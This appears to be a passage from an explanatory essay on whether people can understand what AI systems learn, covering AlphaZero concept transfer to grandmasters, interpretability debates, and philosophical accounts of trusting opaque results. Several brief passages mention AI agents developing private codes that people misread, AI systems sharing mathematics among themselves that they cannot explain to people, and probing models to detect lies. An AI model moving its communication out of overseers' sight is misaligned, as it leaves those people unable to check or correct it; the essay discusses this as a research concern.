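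In 2018 Kim showed that popular methods of interpreting networks did not explain how the networks worked, according to the Russian news site 72news. After a crisis of confidence, she gave up trying to describe whole networks and decided to transfer at least some of their knowledge to people. The reporter Grace Huckins tells the story in the book *The Prediction Revolution*, published on 3 December. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), which summarises an excerpt, reports that Kim borrowed an idea from teaching called the "zone of proximal development", the range of things that learners cannot yet do alone but can do with help.

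### A concept as a direction

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. A neural network estimates which moves look promising and who is winning, and a search program uses those estimates to explore possible continuations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many familiar human concepts in the network's internal activity. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that people did not have.

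When the network processes a position, each of its layers produces a list of numbers. In one of the layers the researchers used, the list has 16,384 entries, so it is a point in a space of 16,384 dimensions. They represented a concept as a direction in that space, which is another list of the same length. If *z* is the network's activity and *v* is the direction, the strength of the concept in a position is

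*v* · *z* = *v*₁*z*₁ + *v*₂*z*₂ + …

For a known concept, such as having a bishop, researchers can find *v* from positions that people have labelled. Nobody can label an unknown concept, so Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's own choices. Its search considers many lines of play and prefers one. They assumed that it had a reason, and that the reason would appear as something the chosen line had more of than the rejected one. They therefore looked for the *v* that solves

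minimise |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + … such that *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*

where *z*ₜ⁺ is the activity along the chosen line and *z*ₜ⁻ the activity along the rejected one. Keeping the total small pushes most of the weights to zero, which strips out irrelevant information.

The example below uses three numbers instead of 16,384. As written, the condition would also accept a direction made only of zeros, so in this example the chosen line has to lead by at least 1.

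| | Activity on the chosen line | Activity on the rejected line |
|---|---|---|
| After one move | 3, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 2 |
| After two moves | 1, 4, 3 | 2, 2, 3 |

No single number is higher on the chosen line both times, but the sum of the first two numbers is higher both times, by 4 to 3 and then by 5 to 4. The solution is *v* = (1, 1, 0), which gives the third number zero weight.

The real comparisons included several rejected lines that branched off at different moves. The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece. They also ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated almost equally, because its choice between them might be arbitrary.

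A direction has 16,384 adjustable weights, so some direction will fit almost any small set of comparisons, and a good fit is not evidence of a real concept. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), describes tests of the method on known concepts. Directions for individual chess pieces met their conditions in 99% of new cases, and those for strategic themes in 92%. Strengthening a theme's direction inside the network also helped AlphaZero solve puzzles on that theme. This last result partly answers the objection that a probe can find a quantity the network never uses, but the researchers ran this test only on themes that people had already named.

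### Filtering the candidates

To find concepts that AlphaZero had learned late in its training, Schut and colleagues started from positions where the program and a somewhat weaker version of it chose different moves. They then applied two filters to the candidate concepts.

The first test was whether another network could learn the concept. For the student, the researchers used an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. When they instead trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, it improved much less. This test removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

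The other filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through the network, then counted the independent patterns of activity in each set. In the layer with 16,384 numbers, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 patterns and the human games 7,857. A concept passed if patterns from AlphaZero's games could rebuild its direction more accurately than the same number of patterns from human games. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

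This measure of novelty reflects what grandmasters play, as AlphaZero's network represents it, not what they know. A player may understand an idea but seldom get the chance to use it. Schut and colleagues accept that novelty is partly subjective, and that describing a new concept in words will always make it resemble old ones.

### The test with four players

The 2023 version thanks the four participants by name: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each of them worked on three or four concepts, different for each player, with about four puzzles per concept in every phase:

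1. The player chose a move in each position and explained the choice. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.
2. The player saw the same positions again with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. Nobody named or described the concept.
3. The player chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts.

The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and last phases at random. They published the scores without saying whose they were.

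| Player | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The paper reports that the fourth player gained 6 points, which would fit a final score of 7 out of 16. Either way, all four players improved. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

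Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that error looks too small. By the usual formula, eight rises, three ties and two falls with a net gain of 11 puzzles give a standard error of at least about 0.32. The average gain is then at most about 2.7 standard errors from zero, which suggests that it was not due to chance, but much less decisively than the reported error would.

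A bigger weakness is that the paper describes no control group of players, although the researchers had used such a comparison for the student network. After seeing twelve examples of AlphaZero's play, a grandmaster might simply expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that top players already look for moves that are not obvious. Kramnik had also co-written the 2022 study of AlphaZero, so at least one participant already knew the program's style well. Researchers could separate the explanations by having other grandmasters study AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions and then take the same final test.

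Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and want a larger study. Outsiders would find it hard to repeat this one, because AlphaZero's code is proprietary and the players' individual answers are private.

### Understanding or imitation

Players' answers were scored by whether they matched AlphaZero's. This rewards imitation, so the players' comments are better evidence of understanding than their scores. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it further along the same diagonal, which tempted Black to attack it with a pawn, and then brought it back to the natural square. After seeing this, the grandmaster explained that the pawn's advance weakened one of Black's plans and gave White's pawns something to attack, which is a reason that would apply in other positions.

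In the same line of play, the researchers also found that once Black's pawn has advanced, White can give up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together. White stands better after this sacrifice, but would be losing if the pawn had not moved. The grandmaster's published comment explains why provoking the pawn's advance is useful but does not mention the sacrifice. The same player found none of AlphaZero's moves on the first four puzzles for this concept, and two on the four new ones.

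Another concept involved giving up material in return for space. One player found AlphaZero's move in one of the puzzles before any teaching, and later explained the plan well. White was a pawn down, but Black could do nothing active, so White had no need to hurry. Yet in a new position the player rejected AlphaZero's move because a rook could defend Black's extra pawn. AlphaZero had evaluated the rook as badly placed there. Although the player could explain the plan in one position, they did not extend it to the next, and de Regt and Dieks's criterion would require them to.

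In the final phase, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one. Schut and colleagues suspect that the players fell back on familiar strategies. Beginners learn to control the centre, develop their pieces and get the king to safety, and these rules help people who can calculate only a few lines. AlphaZero gives less weight to material, plays on the whole board and does not prioritise winning quickly. It can also defend complicated positions by calculating more than any person could. Some of its ideas may therefore be correct for AlphaZero but too risky even for a human player who understands them perfectly.

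Nobody involved could say exactly what the concepts were. The researchers describe one as roughly manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but they warn that such labels oversimplify. To the extent that the teaching worked, the players learned the concepts without anyone stating what they were.

Go players have had a similar experience since DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. In Michelle Kim's article *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*, one leading player says learning from AI is more about developing a gut feeling than reasoning through each move. According to the article, top players have not yet worked out the general principles behind the machines' moves.

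### From chess to science

A grandmaster can win more games without knowing why their play has improved, but if a physicist could reliably pick the best detector design without being able to explain the choice, colleagues would have another source of answers they could not understand. Newsroom America summarises a related point from Huckins, that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles and that scientists would probably be dissatisfied if they could not fully explain their methods to their peers. 72news attributes these reservations to Kim.

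In chess, the researchers could also treat AlphaZero's move as correct, because it plays far better than any person. In science, a network may predict well without having learned a general law, as the orbit predictor showed. Anyone teaching from that network would then pass on its mistakes along with its knowledge.

The search for gravitational-wave detectors may be the closest match to chess, because it produced many designs of varying quality and a simulator can check any prediction about them. Physicists could practise predicting which changes would improve a design, then try to state the rule they were using. Their colleagues could test that rule on new designs, which they couldn't do with an unstated intuition. This would help with Krenn's worry, in the same excerpt, about physics that no physicist can follow.

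Kim does not guarantee that people will learn anything from complicated scientific networks. She told Huckins that she feels some urgency because she has young children and wants them to be able to become experts in something and still have the satisfaction of understanding it deeply.

### A medical finding from inside a model

Scientists can share a finding more easily if it is a quantity they can measure. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* gives the example of researchers who examined the inner workings of a model trained to detect Alzheimer's disease and identified a new class of biomarkers, which are measurable signs of disease.

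A doctor can measure a biomarker without using the model or knowing how it works, so this kind of knowledge avoids the problem the grandmasters had. But what researchers see inside a network is only evidence of what the network relies on, which might be the patients' ages or a difference in how two hospitals stored their samples. Researchers have to test the biomarker on patients whose data the model never saw, preferably at another hospital. Even a biomarker that passes this test may help with diagnosis without explaining what causes the disease.

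### How readable networks are in late 2026

Finding more such quantities depends on tools for interpreting networks, which have a mixed record. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that researchers first hoped to find one neuron for each concept. In 2023 they had early success with combinations of neurons, which they called features. But by 2024 and 2025, different teams were finding different features in the same model, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text. Attempts to use these features, for example to detect lies, generally did no better than simpler methods.

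On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire argued in an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that individual neurons are much more readable than researchers had believed. His main example is a neuron in an image-recognition network that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In 2020 he and his co-authors presented it as a case of a network packing unrelated concepts into one neuron. He now thinks it responds to a V shape they share. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that it also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes suppress it. In a revision on 30 October, Cammarata clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars.

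His numbers come from two language models:

| Model | What Cammarata counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, in 2023 | 307,200 neurons | 1.7% readable |
| GPT-2 XL, in 2026 | A random sample of 500 neurons | About 70% with one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B, in 2026 | Neuron "poles" (a neuron's upward and downward responses, counted separately) | About 90% with one main job, 7% with two related jobs, 2–4% unexplained |

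The GPT-2 XL figures are from Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, and the Qwen figures are from IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi points out that the figures are not directly comparable, though some enthusiasts read them as a jump from 1.7% to 90%. Cammarata used different models, better tools and a different way of counting. With a sample of 500, chance could shift the 70% by only about four points either way. How strictly one defines "one main meaning" affects the result much more.

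Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects to that definition. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Several of the supposedly clean neurons still look mixed to him. He also doubts that reading neurons one at a time can guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron that detects pointed objects might do something different when combined with another.

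That second objection matters most for science. A law of gravity relates masses and distances, so a network that had learned one would probably store it in the connections among many neurons. Someone could label every neuron correctly and still miss the law, much as a reader can understand every word in a proof without following the argument.

Nanda's team had already turned to more limited goals, which he describes in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Another approach is to translate a network's internal activity into text.

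One tool for this is the natural language autoencoder, which Neuronpedia (2026), a public collection of interpretability tools, offers in collaboration with Anthropic. An autoencoder compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. Here the input is a network's internal activity and the compressed form is text. One network describes the activity in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from that description.

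If the two networks only had to rebuild accurately, they could develop a private code, as Facebook's negotiating agents did, so developers also need a way to keep the words close to their ordinary meanings. But ordinary words may not fit a concept that people do not have, which is why Kim's group taught with puzzles. A fluent translation could replace an unfamiliar idea with the nearest familiar one. To check for this, researchers could give people only the text and ask them to predict what the network will do in a new case.

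## Whether some physics is beyond human understanding, and what may be trusted without it

Kim looked for ideas that a strong player could learn with help, but other ideas might be impossible to teach. Matthew Schwartz, the Harvard theorist who told a meeting that AI could give physics thousands of Einsteins, also suggested there that people may be unable to understand a theory of everything. Physics World reports that he compared people to cats, which he thinks will never understand chess. If he is right, physicists will have to decide which results to use without understanding them. They will face much the same decision if he is wrong but understanding takes decades.

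### Arguments for a limit

The philosopher Colin McGinn gave the idea a precise form in 1989. He called a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if that mind cannot form the concepts needed to grasp it. He argued that human minds are closed to whatever property of the brain accounts for consciousness, though he held that the property is entirely natural.

His argument is about consciousness and does not apply directly to physics. The comparison with cats is also weaker than it sounds, because cats do not wonder what chess is, whereas physicists can list what a theory of quantum gravity must do and recognise many failed attempts.

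The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in *The Anthropomorphic Character of Human Science* that science is a joint product of nature and the investigators. Aliens would study the same world, but their science would differ from ours in its formulation, subjects and concepts. In *Extraterrestrial Science*, he concluded that people could not gain intellectual access to the science of remote aliens from their own position. He said the same of science in the remote future, which makes this a weaker limit than McGinn's. Students now learn to read papers on gluons that Newton could not have read, although they have the same kind of brain.

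Some physicists also doubt that aliens would share human physics. Michael Nielsen, a pioneer of quantum computing, suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast that they would probably have very different science and technology. Whiteson, in *Aliens might not have the same physics as us*, argues that if their physics did differ, human theories would be less objective and universal than people often believe. Machines provide a little evidence on both sides. The Columbia program found different variables for the same pendulum each time it restarted, but AlphaZero developed many familiar chess concepts without seeing any human games.

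The economics writer Noah Smith argues in *A conversation with Claude*, an article in his newsletter Noahpinion, that some useful patterns in nature may be too complex for people to understand. He describes human science as compression, in which a law such as the conservation of momentum reduces countless events to a short formula that people can easily share and use. He sees no reason why every useful pattern should be so short. His example is human language, which engineers taught machines to use without writing down simple laws for it. He expects AI to find similar patterns in materials science and biology, but doubts that it could explain them to people.

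Alex Hansen and Sauro Succi (2026), in *A new kind of science*, describe the contrast in numbers. Newton's law of gravity leaves one constant for experiments to determine, and the Standard Model leaves 19, while large language models have hundreds of billions of weights. Hansen and Succi measure the efficiency of a theory as

*f* = *D* / *P*

where *D* is the amount of data it fits and *P* the number of adjustable parameters. They place language models far below 1. This depends on the model, since talkie learned from 260 billion tokens and has 13 billion weights, which gives *f* = 20. But even a model with much less in it than its data can have far too much for a person to read.

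Smith's argument requires patterns that are regular enough for a network to learn from examples but too long for a person to learn. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 yes-or-no features of a material determine whether it is a superconductor. If the answers followed no pattern, the full rule would be a table of 2³⁰ entries, or about 1.07 billion. A phone could store the table, while a person would need 34 years to read it at one entry a second. But no AI system could predict an unmeasured entry, because the other entries would give no clue to it. Protein folding may follow the kind of pattern Smith's argument requires. However, the atoms in a protein obey known quantum mechanics, so this pattern would be a new consequence of accepted theory rather than a new fundamental law.

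### Arguments against a limit

The physicist David Deutsch, in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, claims that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that anyone can explain. If people lack only speed and memory, he argues, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. He regards the claim that people lack something else, and that part of the world would therefore stay inexplicable to them whatever help they had, as no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

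Part of this argument has a solid mathematical basis. In 1936 Alan Turing analysed the steps a clerk takes when calculating by hand, such as reading a symbol, writing another and moving along the paper, and he designed his theoretical computer around them. Anyone with enough paper and time can therefore carry out any computation, including everything an AI program does. But to produce one token, a model like talkie performs roughly two operations for each weight, or 26 billion. A person doing one operation a second, without sleep, would need about 820 years.

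Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, dispute McGinn's reasoning. His conclusion requires that people be unable even to represent the answer to a problem, but they argue that people might be able to represent an answer and still be psychologically unable to grasp it. Quantum mechanics seems to be an example, because physicists state it exactly and use it daily but cannot visualise it in the way Schrödinger wanted.

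### Following every step without grasping the whole

Imagine a clerk with unlimited time who calculates every collision among the roughly 2.5 × 10²² molecules in a sealed litre of air and works out the pressure. Repeating the work for hotter air would give a higher pressure, but the lists of collisions would give the clerk no reason to expect the same in another container. Someone who knows the kinetic theory can see without calculating that heating air in a sealed container raises its pressure. By de Regt and Dieks's criterion, only that person understands the gas, although the clerk has followed every step.

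Turing's result guarantees only that a person can follow the steps of a computation, as a clerk would. It does not show that people can understand whatever a machine works out. Deutsch uses "explanation" to mean more than calculation, so he needs a further argument that anyone who can follow a computation can also find the concepts that make sense of it. Faster computers do not obviously help, because a person who leaves the clerk's work to a computer gets the answer but follows fewer of the steps.

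The same distinction weakens the case for closure. People may fail to grasp a result because they lack a concept they could acquire, as physicists did when Theseus redrew Krenn's quantum experiments as graphs. Under McGinn's definition, a result is closed to people only if no extension of human concepts would ever be enough to grasp it. Half a year of failing to understand the gravitational-wave detectors does not come close to showing that, and even a century would not prove it.

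A practical limit is more plausible than an absolute one. New terms can make a long description short, but people have to learn the terms first. Suppose a machine's theory rested on ten layers of concepts, each taking an able student six years to master. Someone who started at 20 would finish at 80. Each layer would be within human ability, but almost nobody would learn all ten and understand the theory. Specialists could divide the layers among themselves, as mathematicians do with very long proofs, but then perhaps none of them would understand the whole. Better teaching might shorten the course, so the limit would depend partly on how much effort people put into explanation.

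### Epistemic opacity and reliable processes

Scientists already depend on processes they cannot follow. In his work on computer simulations, the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its elements that matter for knowledge. He calls it essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

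Durán and Formanek (2018) point out in *Grounds for trust* that people can lack this knowledge in two ways. They may have no access to the steps, for example because a computer discards each one after using it, or they may have every step but be unable to check them all. Someone with a copy of talkie's weights has access to its whole calculation, but would still need those 820 years to check a single token.

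Scientists could not believe most simulations if they had to check every step first. Durán and Formanek drop that requirement. They propose computational reliabilism, which adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made a good cup today, it will probably make another tomorrow. The same would not follow for a bad machine that made a good cup by luck.

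Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification establishes that the program solves the intended equations, and validation compares its results with the real world.
- **Robustness.** Researchers test whether different models agree. In one example, they compared two very different simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy, starting both from the same conditions.
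- **Past successes and failures.** A method that has worked well in similar cases deserves more trust.
- **Expert knowledge.** This is weak evidence by itself, because one expert's judgement may be idiosyncratic.

These sources need support too. For example, a simulation that uses random numbers can go wrong if its random-number generator is faulty. Durán and Formanek therefore ask for a chain of reliable methods, but admit that they cannot say where it ends. The checks on Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis form such a chain, which ends with confidence in ordinary set theory, about as secure a foundation as mathematics has.

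### How much a record proves

A process can be reliable at one task and useless at a closely related one. The orbit predictor was almost perfect at predicting planets' next positions but poor at predicting the forces between them. A record of success is therefore evidence only for a certain range of tasks, and it is often unclear how wide that range is. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it is a serious difficulty for any account that bases trust on reliability.

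Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends reliabilism to machine learning and warns against equating reliability with accuracy. His example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate "criminals" from "non-criminals". It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had not simply memorised the photographs. Durán still denies that the network's output could justify believing that someone is a criminal. He thinks inspecting the network would not help, because it would only show how the network produced its labels. He wants reliability to rest on scientific standards and expertise as well as accuracy, and these do not support the idea that a face reveals a criminal.

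The score would also be misleading in practice. Suppose 100 people in a town of 10,000 had convictions, and the network were right 95% of the time both for them and for everyone else. It would flag 95 of the 100 people with convictions and 495 of the other 9,900, so about 84% of the people it flagged would have no conviction.

Scientists need to trust a network less if they use it only for ideas. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) separates the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with a claim, from the context of justification, in which they establish it. An opaque network can contribute to discovery while the justification comes from elsewhere. PyTheus's design for entanglement swapping fits this well, because a separate analysis and the Nanjing experiment justified it.

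*From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) objects that scientists cannot separate the two contexts so neatly, because they use a method's record to decide which of its suggestions to pursue. People may also need to trust a result before they can check it. A two-week weather forecast, for example, is useful only to those who trust it before the two weeks are over. In fundamental physics the wait can be far longer. Ancient Athenians rejected Aristarchus's Sun-centred system in the third century BC because it implied that the stars should appear to shift as the Earth moves, and they could see no such shift. The stars do appear to shift, but nobody measured it until 1838.

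### What scientists ask for

David Sutherland puts reproducibility above interpretability, a position close to reliabilism. Admir Greljo, a particle theorist at the University of Basel, told Malone that even if AI systems one day did science on their own, people could verify it by repeating calculations and testing predictions. Malone adds that repeating a result may take more than the data and code, since a model's architecture, training and computing environment can all affect it. Repetition can also miss errors, because a second laboratory that trains the same kind of network on the same flawed data will probably reproduce the flaw.

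Krenn predicts that computers will probably soon produce solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand, according to Vzglyad's *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ* (2026), a Russian newspaper's summary of the excerpt from Huckins's book. He finds this completely unacceptable because, for him, the whole purpose of physics is to understand things from first principles, and he calls the prospect a dystopia for science. But he thinks tools that break such solutions into manageable pieces, possibly neural networks, could prevent it. His position is compatible with Sutherland's, which concerns when a result deserves trust rather than what physics is for.

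Krenn and Champion also have a practical reason to look for explanations. They argue that when a machine solves a problem that people could not, its solution must contain new ideas and tricks. This seems likely for problems that experts have worked on for years. But a search can succeed because millions of small adjustments happen to fit together, and then there might be no general idea to extract.

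Shalyt and colleagues raise the possibility that trying to understand some discoveries could slow science down, because those discoveries might depend on new mathematics that AI systems could share with one another but not explain to people. They offer this as a provocation, and their own programme calls for explicit theories that experiments can prove wrong. They cite the philosopher Mario Bunge, who complained that a theory consisting only of inputs and outputs has no "conceptual handles" to question. When such a theory fails, its users can refit it but cannot find the mistaken assumption.

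One group of scientists can use a tested design while another tries to explain it, as LIGO's physicists could do with Krenn's detector designs. The worry about delay is therefore weaker than it would be if scientists had to explain every result before anyone could use it.

Emmanuel Jeannot, a computer scientist at the French research institute Inria, is more concerned about what happens if nobody finds the explanation. In *The Industrialization of Research* (2026), he fears that scientists could end up with theories that predict accurately but that they cannot argue about, extend or recognise as broken. They might then need AI to explain the theories as well as to produce them, and have no obvious way to end that dependence.

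### The legibility problem

Matthew Carter, a computational biologist, fears that valuable discoveries will be buried in AI-generated output that no human institution can interpret. This is the main risk he describes in his Asimov Press essay on the legibility problem. Even a correct discovery is of little use unless laboratories, hospitals and regulators can turn it into therapies, materials or policies.

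Carter's example of metformin, a diabetes drug whose mechanism is still unclear, shows that a full explanation is not always necessary. He points out that the drug came from a long series of experiments by people, from herbal medicine through chemical purification and animal studies to clinical trials. People understood what each test measured. An AI-designed drug would have no such history, but it could go through the same trials, because a trial measures what happens to patients and doesn't require knowing the mechanism. The example suggests that, at least for drugs, understanding the tests matters more than understanding the mechanism.

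Carter wants to help people understand AI-made science without slowing AI research down. He proposes new places to store AI-made findings so that people can question them, since preprint servers and databases such as UniProt (for proteins) were not designed for the volume of findings AI can produce. He also wants AI systems that explain discoveries instead of making them, and a "translation layer" between human and AI science. He suggests tools for studying whole communities of AI scientists, to track where their concepts depart from human ones.

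Theseus already provides a small translation layer for quantum optics. People can check its translations, and therefore trust them, because each graph corresponds exactly to an experiment. A general system would often lack such a correspondence. It might produce clear but wrong explanations, and readers who could not follow the original would have trouble noticing the errors.

### The cases compared

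The table lists the main check available in each case and an error that could get past it.

| Case | Type of result | What is obscure | Main check | Error it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia pendulum | State variables | What two of the four variables mean | Held-out video | Variables that work only for one apparatus and camera |
| Dark-matter halos | Formula | Why it has this form | Held-out halos | Anything the simulated universe gets wrong |
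| Orbit predictor | Predictions without a law | Which rules the network follows | Held-out orbits | Failure on other tasks, such as forces |
| Gluon amplitudes | Formula with a proof | Little, once someone has written it down | Calculation by hand | A fault in the accepted theory |
| Gravitational-wave detectors | Designs | Why the arrangements are so sensitive | Simulation | Noise or defects missing from the simulator |
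| Thompson's circuit | Working device | How it stores the length of a pulse | Experiment on the chip | Failure on another chip or at another temperature |
| Facebook's agents | Messages | What the altered English means | Success at the task | A code that works but that people misread |
| Navier–Stokes | Proof | Which of the many estimates matter | Proof kernel | A mistake in the paper, which differs from the code |
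| Yang–Mills | Proof | Much of the 1,147-page argument | Proof kernel and audit of the statement | A weak definition that the auditors also overlook |
| AlphaZero | Chess concepts | How to put them into words | New puzzles | Imitation without understanding |

A proof kernel provides the most reliable check, but only of mathematics. Science 2.0 points out that a consistent theory can describe a coherent universe that is not the real one. Experiments test nature, but only under the conditions that experimenters try.

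Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026), in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, regard the lack of anything like Lean for physics analyses as a central open problem. They describe errors that ordinary checks can miss. If a network trained on simulated collisions learns to exploit a flaw in the simulation, it will pass every test on simulated data but fail unpredictably on real data. Physicists also test networks on "control regions", parts of the real data where they expect no new signal, but these may not resemble the region where a discovery would appear.

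Several checks are better than one only if they have different weaknesses. If two independent checks each miss 10% of errors, together they miss 1%. If both rely on the same faulty simulator, they may still miss 10%. For the gravitational-wave detectors, a prototype would therefore be a much better additional check than another run of the same software.

### Different standards for different uses

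Measured performance is enough to trust many devices and tools. Grosso and colleagues give the example of a program that identifies the particles behind a spray of debris in a collider. Once physicists have measured how often it succeeds under the relevant conditions, they do not need to know why it classified any one collision as it did. If it finds 60% of the interesting events when a better program would find 80%, they need about a third more data to collect the same number. The result remains valid as long as they account for the lower rate. Physicists can also use an opaque program to suggest where to look, provided they test the suggestion on data the program did not use.

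Theorists need more than accurate predictions, because they want to apply results where nobody has tested them. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* gives the example of James Clerk Maxwell, who replaced a patchwork of laws about electricity and magnetism with a few equations. Those equations implied electromagnetic waves of frequencies nobody had detected, which became the basis for radio. A program trained on the measurements of the time might have predicted them all perfectly without leading anyone to radio. For the same reason, Grosso and colleagues say that physicists need more from a program than a report of a statistically significant anomaly. They need to know what is unusual about the events before they can tell a new particle from a faulty detector or design the next search.

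Mathematicians can safely build on a theorem whose proof they do not understand, if a kernel has checked the proof and the statement means what they think it means. The Navier–Stokes case showed that they should be more careful with the lemmas in an accompanying paper.

The standard for trust should be highest where mistakes are serious or irreversible. The Large Hadron Collider produces 40 million proton collisions a second, far more than anyone can store, so automatic systems select which to keep within microseconds. If they consistently discard the traces of a new particle, no later analysis can recover those traces. Grosso and colleagues accept that individual decisions may stay unexplained, but they want physicists to understand the overall strategy well enough to see what kinds of event it might lose.

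A track record long enough to rule out rare disasters is hard to obtain. If each trial of a process fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. So 300 flawless trials are reasonable evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Similar evidence that it is below one in a million requires about three million flawless trials, all under conditions like those of actual use.

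Few experimental devices will ever have such a record, and an explanation is most valuable for those that don't. If engineers could explain a circuit like Thompson's, they would know which conditions to test first. Without either an explanation or a long record, they can still limit the damage from a failure, for example by keeping a conventional circuit ready to take over, but this works only if they can detect the failure in time.
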